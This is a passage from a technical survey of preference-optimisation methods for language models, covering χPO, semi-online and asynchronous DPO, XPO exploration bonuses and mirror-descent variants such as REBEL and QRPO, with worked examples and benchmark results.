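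Their method, χPO, adds a penalty on the χ² divergence. Up to constants, this is the average of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself over the policy's responses, where the KL divergence averages its logarithm. A large ratio therefore costs far more. The derivation follows that of DPO. Write the penalty as $\beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, f\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, with $f(z) = z\log z$ for KL alone and $f(z) = \tfrac12 (z-1)^2 + z \log z$ for the mixture. At the optimum, the reward minus $\beta f'$ must be the same for every response, so

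$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \phi\left(\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right) + \text{a constant for each prompt}, \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The constant cancels in the difference between two rewards, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did. In code, χPO is DPO with $z + \log z$ in place of $\log z$, plus a limit on the difference between two implied rewards. The KL penalty is still needed, because under a χ² penalty alone the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and the equation then fails.

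Under the mixed penalty, the optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by at most about $1 + R/\beta$, or 21 in the case above. For example, a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times might mistakenly have a fitted reward of 2, while all other responses have a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives this response 99.8% of the time. Under the mixed penalty, its probability rises about 18-fold, to 0.0018%.

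The extra caution lowers the mean reward when the rewards are right. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the mixed penalty gives probabilities of 0.326, 0.335 and 0.339, and a mean reward of 1.01 instead of 1.35. A developer can compensate by lowering $\beta$, which with χPO raises the largest possible ratio in proportion to $1/\beta$ rather than exponentially.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs much weaker coverage than DPO. They measure how well the data cover a policy $\pi$ by the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over its own responses. This is 1 for the reference policy, 1.75 for the optimal policy in the three-response example, and 5 for always answering C. With a suitable $\beta$, the policy that χPO finds falls short of any chosen policy $\pi$ by at most the order of

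$$e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi} \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $C^\pi$ is the coverage of that one policy, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, and a factor for the range of the implied rewards is left out. The corresponding result for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy of all. A simpler repair, adding a term to the DPO loss that imitates good responses, does not achieve the same guarantee in general.

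The guarantee still assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy under the mixed penalty, so misspecification remains a problem for χPO. Huang and colleagues also have no way to find the best $\beta$ from the data. In practice, the assumption that the compared responses come from the reference policy causes the most trouble, because developers often reuse public comparisons of other models' responses. Rafailov and colleagues recommended first training the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses in such a dataset, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

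*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows how training can fail when a response is rare in the data. In its example, the reference policy is uniform over three responses, and the data cover a good response well but include a poor one in only a single comparison. If the reward gap is 1, the poor response wins that comparison 27% of the time by chance, and training then raises its probability. The paper proves that in such cases, with a probability of at least 10%, the trained policy falls short of the best one by more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This holds for DPO at every $\beta$ and for χPO at any $\beta$ up to one third. A good response that is rare in the data can also lose by chance, and training then damages a reference policy that was already the best available.

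POWER-DL gives less weight to responses that the preference data covers poorly and gradually adjusts labels that look unreliable. It scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark. Developers can also address the mismatch directly by collecting comparisons on responses from the model in training, but then they have to generate responses during training again, a step that DPO had removed.

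## Online DPO: how often the training responses must be refreshed

As DPO training goes on, the policy's responses become less like those in its fixed dataset. Online versions of DPO therefore sample new responses from the improving policy, have people or a reward model compare them, and train on the new pairs. How much this generation slows training depends partly on how often the model generating the responses must be updated to match the policy being trained. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that updating the generating model every ten gradient steps works nearly as well, on most measures, as updating it every step.

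### From a few large rounds to fresh responses at every step

The earliest compromise was iterative DPO, which trains in a few large rounds. In each round, the current policy answers every prompt, a judge or reward model picks the pairs, and DPO trains on the whole set before new responses are generated. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), on a chat model from the Chinese company 01.AI, describes DPO on a fixed dataset followed by two such rounds. In both rounds, the latest policy generated 16 responses per prompt, and a reward model's scores determined which two formed the pair.

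Online DPO uses the same loss as offline DPO but samples new responses for every gradient step. The gradient treats these responses as fixed, so it omits a term for how changes to the policy affect which responses are compared. Bilevel methods restore this term.

The table counts the work for one training pair in forward passes, assuming that all networks are the same size.

| | Offline DPO | Online DPO, 2 responses per prompt | Online DPO, 16 responses per prompt |
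|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Scoring with the reward model | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Reference policy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Updating the policy | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 40 |

Online DPO also uses more memory than offline DPO. Offline DPO stores 5 numbers per parameter, and the reward model adds a sixth. If generation and training run at the same time on separate processors, the generators also need their own read-only copy of the policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* calls this copy and the one being trained a "shadow pair". The extra copy brings the total to 7, still fewer than PPO's 10, because online DPO has no value model.

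### The Meta experiments

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the synchronisation interval $s$. A separate copy of the policy writes the responses and receives the latest weights every $s$ gradient steps. Training is fully online at $s = 1$ and becomes offline DPO at $s = \infty$, because the copy never changes. They call the values in between semi-online. At $s = 10$, the responses come from a policy 0 to 9 steps old.

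All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On mathematics problems from the NuminaMath dataset, a program checked the final answers, and each training pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. Training skipped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. Open-ended instructions can't be checked this way, so a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored responses to 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and training paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. For comparison, other runs used GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value network.

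The mathematics results, as percentages of correct answers, were as follows.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The standard errors are about 1.2 to 1.6 points on Math500, 0.5 on NuminaMath and 4 to 7 on AMC23. Offline DPO scores clearly lower on Math500 and NuminaMath, while the differences among the last four rows are mostly small enough to be noise. Even responses from a policy up to 99 steps old were recent enough for training.

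For the instruction-following task, two chat benchmarks each used two versions of GPT-4 as judges. The columns below use the labels from the paper's later table because its main results table appears to swap two headings.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
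| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the two judges, online DPO scored 58% higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval and 44% higher on Arena-Hard. Updating the policy's copy every ten steps kept nearly all of this gain on three of the four measures. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, it scored 7 points lower than online DPO, a gap too large to attribute to the uncertainty in the scores. Updating every 100 steps was too unstable to use on this task with the chosen settings. With only 1,000 prompts, 32 steps make a full pass over the data, so at $s = 100$ the policy would go through all the prompts about three times before its copy was updated.

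In online training on mathematics, responses sometimes collapsed to very short ones, and the risk was greater if the reference policy stayed fixed. Updating the reference policy along with the generating copy helped, but it also changes the objective. In the three-response example, suppose the developer solves two rounds exactly at $\beta = 1$, using the first solution as the reference for the second. The second solution is (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), the same as a single round at $\beta = 0.5$ with the original reference. Each further update weakens the original penalty again.

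Fresh responses also don't correct the reward. Online DPO on the instruction prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of prompt gave 57.3%, and slightly better chat scores than training on instruction prompts alone.

### What a longer interval saves

With a longer interval, an older copy of the policy generates the responses, but their number stays the same because every prompt in every batch still gets new ones. In the instruction experiment, 1,500 steps make about 47 passes over the prompts, so a full online or semi-online run generates about 47 sets of responses, while offline DPO generates one.

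Synchronising less often reduces the time spent copying weights and waiting for responses. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, each synchronisation copies about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and $s = 10$ requires a tenth as many synchronisations as $s = 1$. More importantly, the generating copy can answer all the prompts for the next $s$ steps in parallel. Suppose the generators are fully busy for 10 seconds per batch and then wait another 10 seconds for a few long responses to finish. With $s = 10$, they can work through ten batches before waiting, which reduces the average wait from 10 seconds per step to one. Lanchantin and colleagues make the general argument but did not time their runs, so the saving in their setup is unknown.

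### Generating and training at the same time

Even with a long interval, the generators must eventually wait for the trainer to produce new weights. Asynchronous training removes this wait. In the pipelines that *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes, the generators keep generating responses with whatever version of the policy they have. The trainer updates the policy as soon as enough responses are ready, and publishes the new weights without stopping generation.

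If generation and training run on separate processors but take turns, each set of processors is idle while the other works. Running both at once reduces the time per step from the sum of the two times to the longer of the two. When generation takes 58% of the time, this overlap speeds up training by a factor of at most 1.7, and overlap alone can never speed it up by more than a factor of 2. Measured gains can be larger because asynchronous generators also no longer wait for the slowest response in each batch.

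In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on responses up to two steps old for a long mathematics task with tool use. Their method matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105, which is 2.5 times as fast. They also cite speed-ups of up to 3 times for earlier systems, including asynchronous RLHF, which separated generation from learning in preference training. Part of their own speed-up may come from changes to the learning algorithm, since they compare the time to reach a given accuracy rather than the time per step.

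Asynchronous training makes responses stale. Staleness is the number of updates between the policy that wrote a response and the policy that learns from it. Systems usually cap it. *DORA* (2026), for example, allows the two versions to differ by at most $K$. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the staleness that builds up during generation from the staleness that builds up while the finished response waits for the trainer. Long responses accumulate more staleness during generation, so a strict cap can exclude them more often than short ones. In the same paper's experiments on Qwen3-8B, allowing staler responses slowed early training.

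### How stale is too stale

Most measurements of the limit on staleness use GRPO or similar methods, usually on mathematics. These methods assume that the current policy generated the responses. They correct for staleness with an importance weight, which is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The weight is a product over tokens, so small changes compound. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight is $1.01^{500} \approx 145$.

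A few large weights can then dominate an update, and the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, measures how much they do. For eight responses, seven with weight 1 and one with weight 20, it is 1.8, so the batch is about as informative as two responses. In the *Stable Asynchrony* experiments, a standard method that limits the largest weights collapsed on MATH problems at a staleness of 10 steps, and the effective sample size fell before the collapse. *Stable Asynchrony* therefore lowers the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size, which would roughly halve the rate in this example. Together with a better baseline for the rewards, this kept training stable at a staleness of up to 128 steps.

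*GAC* (2026) tests Qwen3-8B on seven reasoning benchmarks after training with responses 16 steps old. With existing corrections for stale responses, the model scored four to five points below synchronous training. With the paper's own method, which controls how closely the gradients of successive steps align, it scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. When responses were 32 steps old, uncorrected GRPO collapsed.

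The number of steps that training can safely run between refreshes depends on the learning rate, which determines how far the policy moves in each step. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two small Llama models with different combinations of synchronisation interval and learning rate, and found that stability depended on the product of the two. The 3-billion-parameter model was stable when the product was $2.56 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. For example, at an interval of 32, it ran for about 1,400 steps without collapsing at a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-8}$, but collapsed after 320 steps at $10^{-7}$. Runs that eventually collapsed could improve at first, so a short test can make an unstable setting look safe.

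Near this limit, doubling the refresh interval requires halving the learning rate. If training then needs about twice as many steps, generating the extra responses can easily take more time than the reduced waiting saves.

These limits may not apply to online DPO. Its loss compares two responses and needs no importance weight, regardless of their source, which may be why a refresh interval of 100 worked on mathematics in the Meta experiments. But training was unstable at the same interval on instruction tasks, so DPO also has limits, which likewise depend on the task and the settings.

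### Why fresh samples can still miss the best response

Sampling from the current policy helps only if the samples include good responses. If the reference policy gives the best response a probability of one in a million, both that policy and a slightly improved one are unlikely to produce it, so annotators will probably never have the chance to prefer it.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can happen with only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which online DPO can fail for as many as

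$$\tfrac12\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, each with one new comparison. With a probability that does not shrink as $\beta$ falls, every policy up to that point scores at least 1/8 below the optimum. The number of rounds is about 6 at $\beta = 0.05$, 260 at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. A small $\beta$ allows the policy to move far from the reference, but the policy must first discover where to go.

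Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other, $\tilde y_i$. After $t$ rounds, the new policy minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i|x_i)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The second sum is smaller when the policy gives less probability to responses that the reference policy has already produced, so the loss favours policies that try something else.

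Suppose that in the three-response example the reference policy has so far produced only A and B, so the DPO loss does not determine C's probability. Among the policies that fit the comparisons, XPO favors those that put little probability on A and B, and therefore a lot on C, so the next round probably includes C. The policy has then found C if it is a good response, and the new comparison lowers its probability again if it is a bad one. Reinforcement learning theorists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

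The bonus requires no extra generation because it reuses a response from the pair. But it makes the loss non-convex even for simple policies, and therefore harder to minimise. The guarantee assumes that each round finds the exact minimum.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

With a suitable $\alpha$, the best policy that XPO produces in $T$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at most the order of

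$$(V + R)\, e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

leaving out logarithms of $T$. Here $R$ is the range of the rewards and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent. $V$ is a bound on the implied rewards, such that $|\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})| \le V$ for every policy and response. The proof also assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the optimal policy.

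The main improvement is in $C_{\text{cov}}$, the coverability. It asks how well the best possible data distribution $\mu$ could cover all the policies:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\, \max_{\pi,\,y}\, \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}$$

The developer does not need to know $\mu$. If there are two possible responses and $\mu$ gives each a probability of one half, the ratio is at most 2, however rare the better response is under the reference policy. Offline DPO's guarantee has $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the denominator instead, and the ratio can then be as large as $e^{V/\beta}$. For text, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small only if the possible policies are similar enough for one distribution to cover them all.

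Xie and colleagues tested XPO over three large rounds on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The model trained with XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for iterative DPO without the bonus. They warn that changing the random seed can shift the win rate by 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be due to chance. Both methods used two responses per prompt. A published model that chose its pairs from eight responses per prompt scored 31.7 and 23.1, so generating four times as many responses gave no consistent advantage on these two benchmarks.

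### Large reward gaps and ineffective bonuses

The error bound in XPO's guarantee contains the factor $e^{2R}$ and falls only with the square root of $T$, so the number of comparisons needed grows as $e^{4R}$, which is about 3,000 for $R = 2$ and 485 million for $R = 5$. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this growth to comparisons against weak opponents. If a reference response has a reward of 0, a response with a reward of 5 beats it 99.3% of the time and one with a reward of 6 beats it 99.8% of the time. Telling these two apart by their win rates against the reference takes many comparisons, whereas in a direct comparison the better one would win 73% of the time.

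SE-POPO divides training into about $R$ stages. In each stage, a fixed policy, the opponent, writes the second response. The policy found in one stage becomes the opponent in the next, so the opponent keeps getting stronger. The bonus encourages policies that might beat the opponent more often, whereas earlier bonuses encouraged policies that might earn a high reward. The number of comparisons needed then grows as $R^7$, without an exponential factor, which is still a steep increase. The main proof assumes that each preference probability is a weighted sum of known features, but the appendix extends the result to more general models.

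Chen and colleagues also ran three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where DPO scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, XPO 38.2 and SE-POPO 40.1. This order matches the theory, but the differences are small compared with the seed-to-seed variation that Xie and colleagues reported. XPO and SE-POPO also wrote slightly longer responses than DPO, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus, since longer texts have lower probabilities. In a separate test of plain iterative DPO, the third-round policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when the current policy wrote both training responses, and 89.4% when the reference policy wrote one of them.

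Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a different flaw in the theory behind several bonuses. In its original form, the bonus is larger when the fitted reward function has a higher best achievable score, $\beta \log Z(x)$. But adding a constant to every reward raises this score without changing the best policy, so the bonus can grow without any exploration. With several other divergences in place of KL, the same kind of bonus pulls the policy towards the reference.

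XPO as implemented does not have this flaw, because its extra term acts directly on the probabilities of reference responses. Li and colleagues show that it is a special case of a wider family of bonuses that do encourage rare responses. In their tests with the KL penalty, XPO's win rate over the starting model was 79.7% on Mistral and 72.4% on Llama, compared with 78.4% and 73.1% for DPO. Their own bonuses scored 79.7% to 81.0% on Mistral and 74.3% to 75.0% on Llama.

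The gain was larger on a task that calls for exploration. Li and colleagues kept only the mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts. They then measured how often at least one of 16 answers was correct on three other problem sets. The average was 56.9% after DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with the new bonuses. An exploration bonus is probably most useful for hard problems like these, where good responses exist but seldom appear in ordinary samples.

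### Choosing prompts before generating responses

The policy learns very little from some prompts, and skipping them saves generation as well as training. Most selection methods save only training, because they generate and score responses to every prompt before choosing which pairs to keep. DOTA, from *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first selects promising prompts, in repeated cycles, and generates responses only for those.

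DOTA estimates a pair's value from the size of the gradient it would produce, since a small gradient means that the policy already fits the preference. Computing this size exactly requires both the policy and the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two stay close in online training, so the reference term has little effect and a log-likelihood ratio under the current policy is enough. Computing that ratio takes one run of the current policy. The approximation should be less accurate when the reference stays fixed and the policy moves far from it.

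DOTA reduced total computation by a factor of three without lowering performance in tests on Llama-3-8B and two smaller Qwen models across 13 tasks. If generation takes 58% of the time, eliminating it would reduce the total by a factor of only 2.4, so a threefold reduction requires cutting both generation and training.

A random subset of the same size is the natural baseline for any selection method. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random choice with a method that first selects prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then selects response pairs with a large gap in implied reward. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method brought little or no improvement in win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle as random choice, though it did prevent some runs of Gemma-2B from losing general ability. Unlike DOTA, it generates responses before selecting,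 so this result does not contradict DOTA's saving.

Oh and colleagues also found that some policies trained against a weak reward model won more than 90% of comparisons scored by that model, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

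## Mirror-descent updates: approximating the normalising constant

Online DPO learns only from which response in each pair won. A reward model also gives the size of the gap between the two responses, which policy mirror descent uses. The method repeatedly solves a small version of the RLHF problem, with the penalty measured from the current policy instead of a fixed reference. Each small problem has a known solution, but it again contains a normalising constant that nobody can compute for real text.

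Developers can cancel the normalising constant, change the rewards so that the constant has a simple formula, or approximate it. The approximation that takes the least computation uses the average reward. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes the policy less at each step than the exact update would, which makes training more stable.

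### A small problem around the current policy

At step $t$, policy mirror descent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t\big)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. The solution has the same form as before:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_t(y|x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad Z_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[\exp\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)\big]$$

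The table shows exact steps in the three-response example with $\tau = 1$.

| Steps | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.925 | 1.92 |

The exponentials multiply, so $t$ steps with penalty $\tau$ lead to the same policy as one step with penalty $\tau/t$. A series of easy problems can therefore replace a hard one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that after $t$ exact steps the mean reward falls short of the maximum by at most $\tau \log C_{\text{base}} / t$, where $C_{\text{base}}$ is the average number of responses it takes to sample a best one from the starting model. In the example $C_{\text{base}}$ is 5, so the bound after three steps is 0.54, and the actual shortfall is 0.08.

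Each step weakens the original penalty, as happens when online DPO updates its reference policy, so repeated steps move the policy towards the highest reward instead of the RLHF optimum. This is less of a problem when a program checks mathematics answers than when the reward is a fitted model with errors the policy can exploit. Developers can stop early, or they can subtract $\beta \log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at each step. If they subtract this term and $\tau$ is at least as large as $\beta$, exact steps converge to the RLHF optimum.

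### Fitting the step by regression

Taking logarithms of the solution gives a target for each response:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\tau} - \log Z_t(x)$$

Developers can train a network $\pi_\theta$ to match these targets by minimising a squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\tfrac12\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\tau} + \log Z_t(x)\right)^2\right]$$

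The average is over responses from $\pi_t$, which stays fixed during the fit, so one large batch of responses can be used for many gradient steps without importance weights. The method also needs no value model. Each response takes one forward pass to generate, one to score and one to find its probability under $\pi_t$, plus the equivalent of three for the update. The total is equivalent to 6 forward passes, compared with 10 for PPO. The stored numbers per parameter fall from 10 to 5, or to 6 if the developer keeps a penalty towards the original reference policy.

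The difficulty is estimating $\log Z_t(x)$. The obvious method is to average $\exp(r/\tau)$ over a group of sampled responses and take the logarithm, but a few rare responses can dominate the average. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, the policy is right 1% of the time, and $\tau = 0.05$. A correct answer then contributes $e^{20}$, or 485 million, and a wrong one contributes 1. The true $\log Z$ is 15.4. In a group of 16 responses, there is an 85% chance that none is correct. The estimate of $\log Z$ is then 0, and the fit would leave the probability of wrong answers unchanged. If exactly one is correct, the estimate is 17.2, and the fit would divide that probability by about 30 million.

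Estimating $Z$ can be even harder with learned rewards. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and the penalty weight is 0.1, a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples.

Some systems estimate $Z$ from the group anyway. OAPL, an algorithm from *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), does so with an adjustable smoothing parameter. With little smoothing, the estimate of $\tau \log Z$ approaches the highest reward in the group, and with a great deal it approaches the mean. *KARL* (2026) reports stable training of large mixture-of-experts models with OAPL. (These models use only part of the network for each token.)

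Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, explain why the smoothing matters. Changing the constant subtracted from every reward changes the target in this regression, although it does not in ordinary policy-gradient training. If the subtracted value is below $\tau \log Z$, the update is more cautious than the exact one. If it is above, the update is more aggressive, and the policy may soon produce nearly the same response every time. An estimate that scatters around the exact value can fall on either side. In practice, OAPL smooths its estimate more than the theory prescribes, which moves the estimate towards the mean reward and makes the update more cautious.

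### Removing the constant exactly

REBEL, from Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, cancels $Z$ by subtraction, as DPO does. It samples two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to each prompt and minimises

$$\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)} - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

If the fit is perfect, the result is the exact mirror-descent step. REBEL also uses the size of the reward gap, which DPO discards. DPO may count a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 5 each as one win, whereas REBEL's target is 50 times as large for the second pair.

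REBEL is closely related to the natural policy gradient, an older algorithm that measures step size by the change in the policy rather than in the parameters. Gao and colleagues show that applying one iteration of Gauss–Newton, a standard least-squares method, to REBEL's loss gives the natural policy gradient. That iteration requires inverting a matrix with a row and column for every parameter, which would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. REBEL instead minimises the loss with ordinary gradient steps.

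Real fits are imperfect. If each regression has a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ on the kind of responses it was trained on, the best of $T$ policies falls short of a comparison policy $\pi$ by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + \sqrt{C\,\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio between the probability of a response under $\pi$ and its probability under the distribution that supplies $y'$. More steps reduce only the first term. To reduce the second, a developer needs more accurate fits or better coverage.

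With models of 2.8 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO and 63.1% for iterative DPO. The order was the same at 1.4 billion parameters. REBEL also moved further from the reference policy than PPO, with a KL divergence of 29.0 against 27.2, which may explain part of its lead. It ran faster than PPO and used less memory, mainly because it has no value model to train.

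In an experiment on Llama 3 8B that used a whole dataset per round, REBEL improved little after the first round. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 48.3% in the first round, and was 50.0% after the second and 49.7% after the third. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 34.5 after the first round to 30.0 after the third. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the prompts.

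Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) takes a different route and changes the reward so that $Z$ has a known value. It replaces a response's reward with its quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher. If rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards were. The normalising constant is then the same for every prompt:

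$$Z = \int_0^1 \exp(q/\beta)\, dq = \beta\big(\exp(1/\beta) - 1\big)$$

QRPO can therefore learn from a single response to a prompt and use a fixed dataset. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta \log Z$ is 0.77, so responses above the 77th percentile gain probability and the others lose it. The probability of the best response rises about tenfold, and that of a median response falls to about a fifteenth of its original value.

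The formula fails if rewards take only a few values. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the quantiles are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The formula gives $Z = 1.72$, but the true value is 2.04. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate calculation for such cases.

QRPO still has sampling noise, because developers must estimate the quantile from reference responses. With 20 responses, the standard error for a median response is 0.11, which changes the target log-ratio by about 1.1 at $\beta = 0.1$. This error is large, but far smaller than the error from estimating $Z$ directly. QRPO also has a different optimum from RLHF, because it rewards a response's rank regardless of how much better the response is than the next one.

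Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method and selected the best on validation data. For Llama 8B trained on Magpie-Air, a chat dataset, QRPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.7% for DPO and 46.3% for REBEL. On UltraFeedback, it led DPO by about 10 points. With Mistral 7B, it led by about two points on Magpie-Air and tied on UltraFeedback. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO scored 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. These experiments kept the reference policy fixed, so they tested REBEL without its repeated updates, and they did not include PPO.

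### Replacing the constant with an average

The developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2, models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a simpler approximation, which Xu and colleagues analyse. It replaces $\tau \log Z_t(x)$ with the mean reward $\bar r(x)$ of responses from the current policy. The target for each log-ratio becomes

$$\frac{r(x,y) - \bar r(x)}{\tau}$$

The average reward of a group of responses is a much steadier estimate than an average of exponentials. It is below $\tau \log Z$ unless all rewards are equal, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. Apart from sampling error, the mean-reward update is therefore always more cautious than the exact step.

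Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) applies a similar idea to win rates. The win rate of a response is the probability that people prefer it to a random response from the current policy. SPPO uses the win rate as the reward and replaces $\tau \log Z$ with the constant ½. This constant is exactly the mean reward, because two responses from the same policy are equally likely to win and so the average win rate is ½. In the three-response example, the win rates of A, B and C against the reference policy are 0.354, 0.569 and 0.760, and their average, weighted by the reference probabilities, is 0.5. SPPO doesn't need to estimate a baseline, but it needs several comparisons per response to estimate the win rates.

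### What the mean-reward update optimises

The mean-reward update differs from the exact step even with unlimited samples. In the three-response example with $\tau = 1$, the mean reward is 0.7 and $\log Z$ is 1.027, so every target is 0.327 too high. Meeting all three targets would require probabilities that add up to 1.387, which is impossible, so the fit must miss the targets by amounts that the squared error determines.

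Write $\rho(y) = \pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)$ for the factor by which a response's probability changes. Minimising the squared error, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives this condition for every response:

$$\log \rho(y) + \frac{\lambda}{\tau^2}\, \rho(y) = \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{\tau}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, and its value makes the probabilities add up to one. The condition has an exact solution in terms of the Lambert-W function, which is the inverse of $w e^w$:

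$$\rho(y) = \exp\left(\frac{r(y) - \bar r}{\tau} - W\left(\frac{\lambda}{\tau^2} \exp\left(\frac{r(y) - \bar r}{\tau}\right)\right)\right)$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.214.

| Response | Target log-ratio | Fitted log-ratio | Difference | New probability | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.70 | −0.80 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.322 | 0.292 |
| C | 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.453 | 0.529 |

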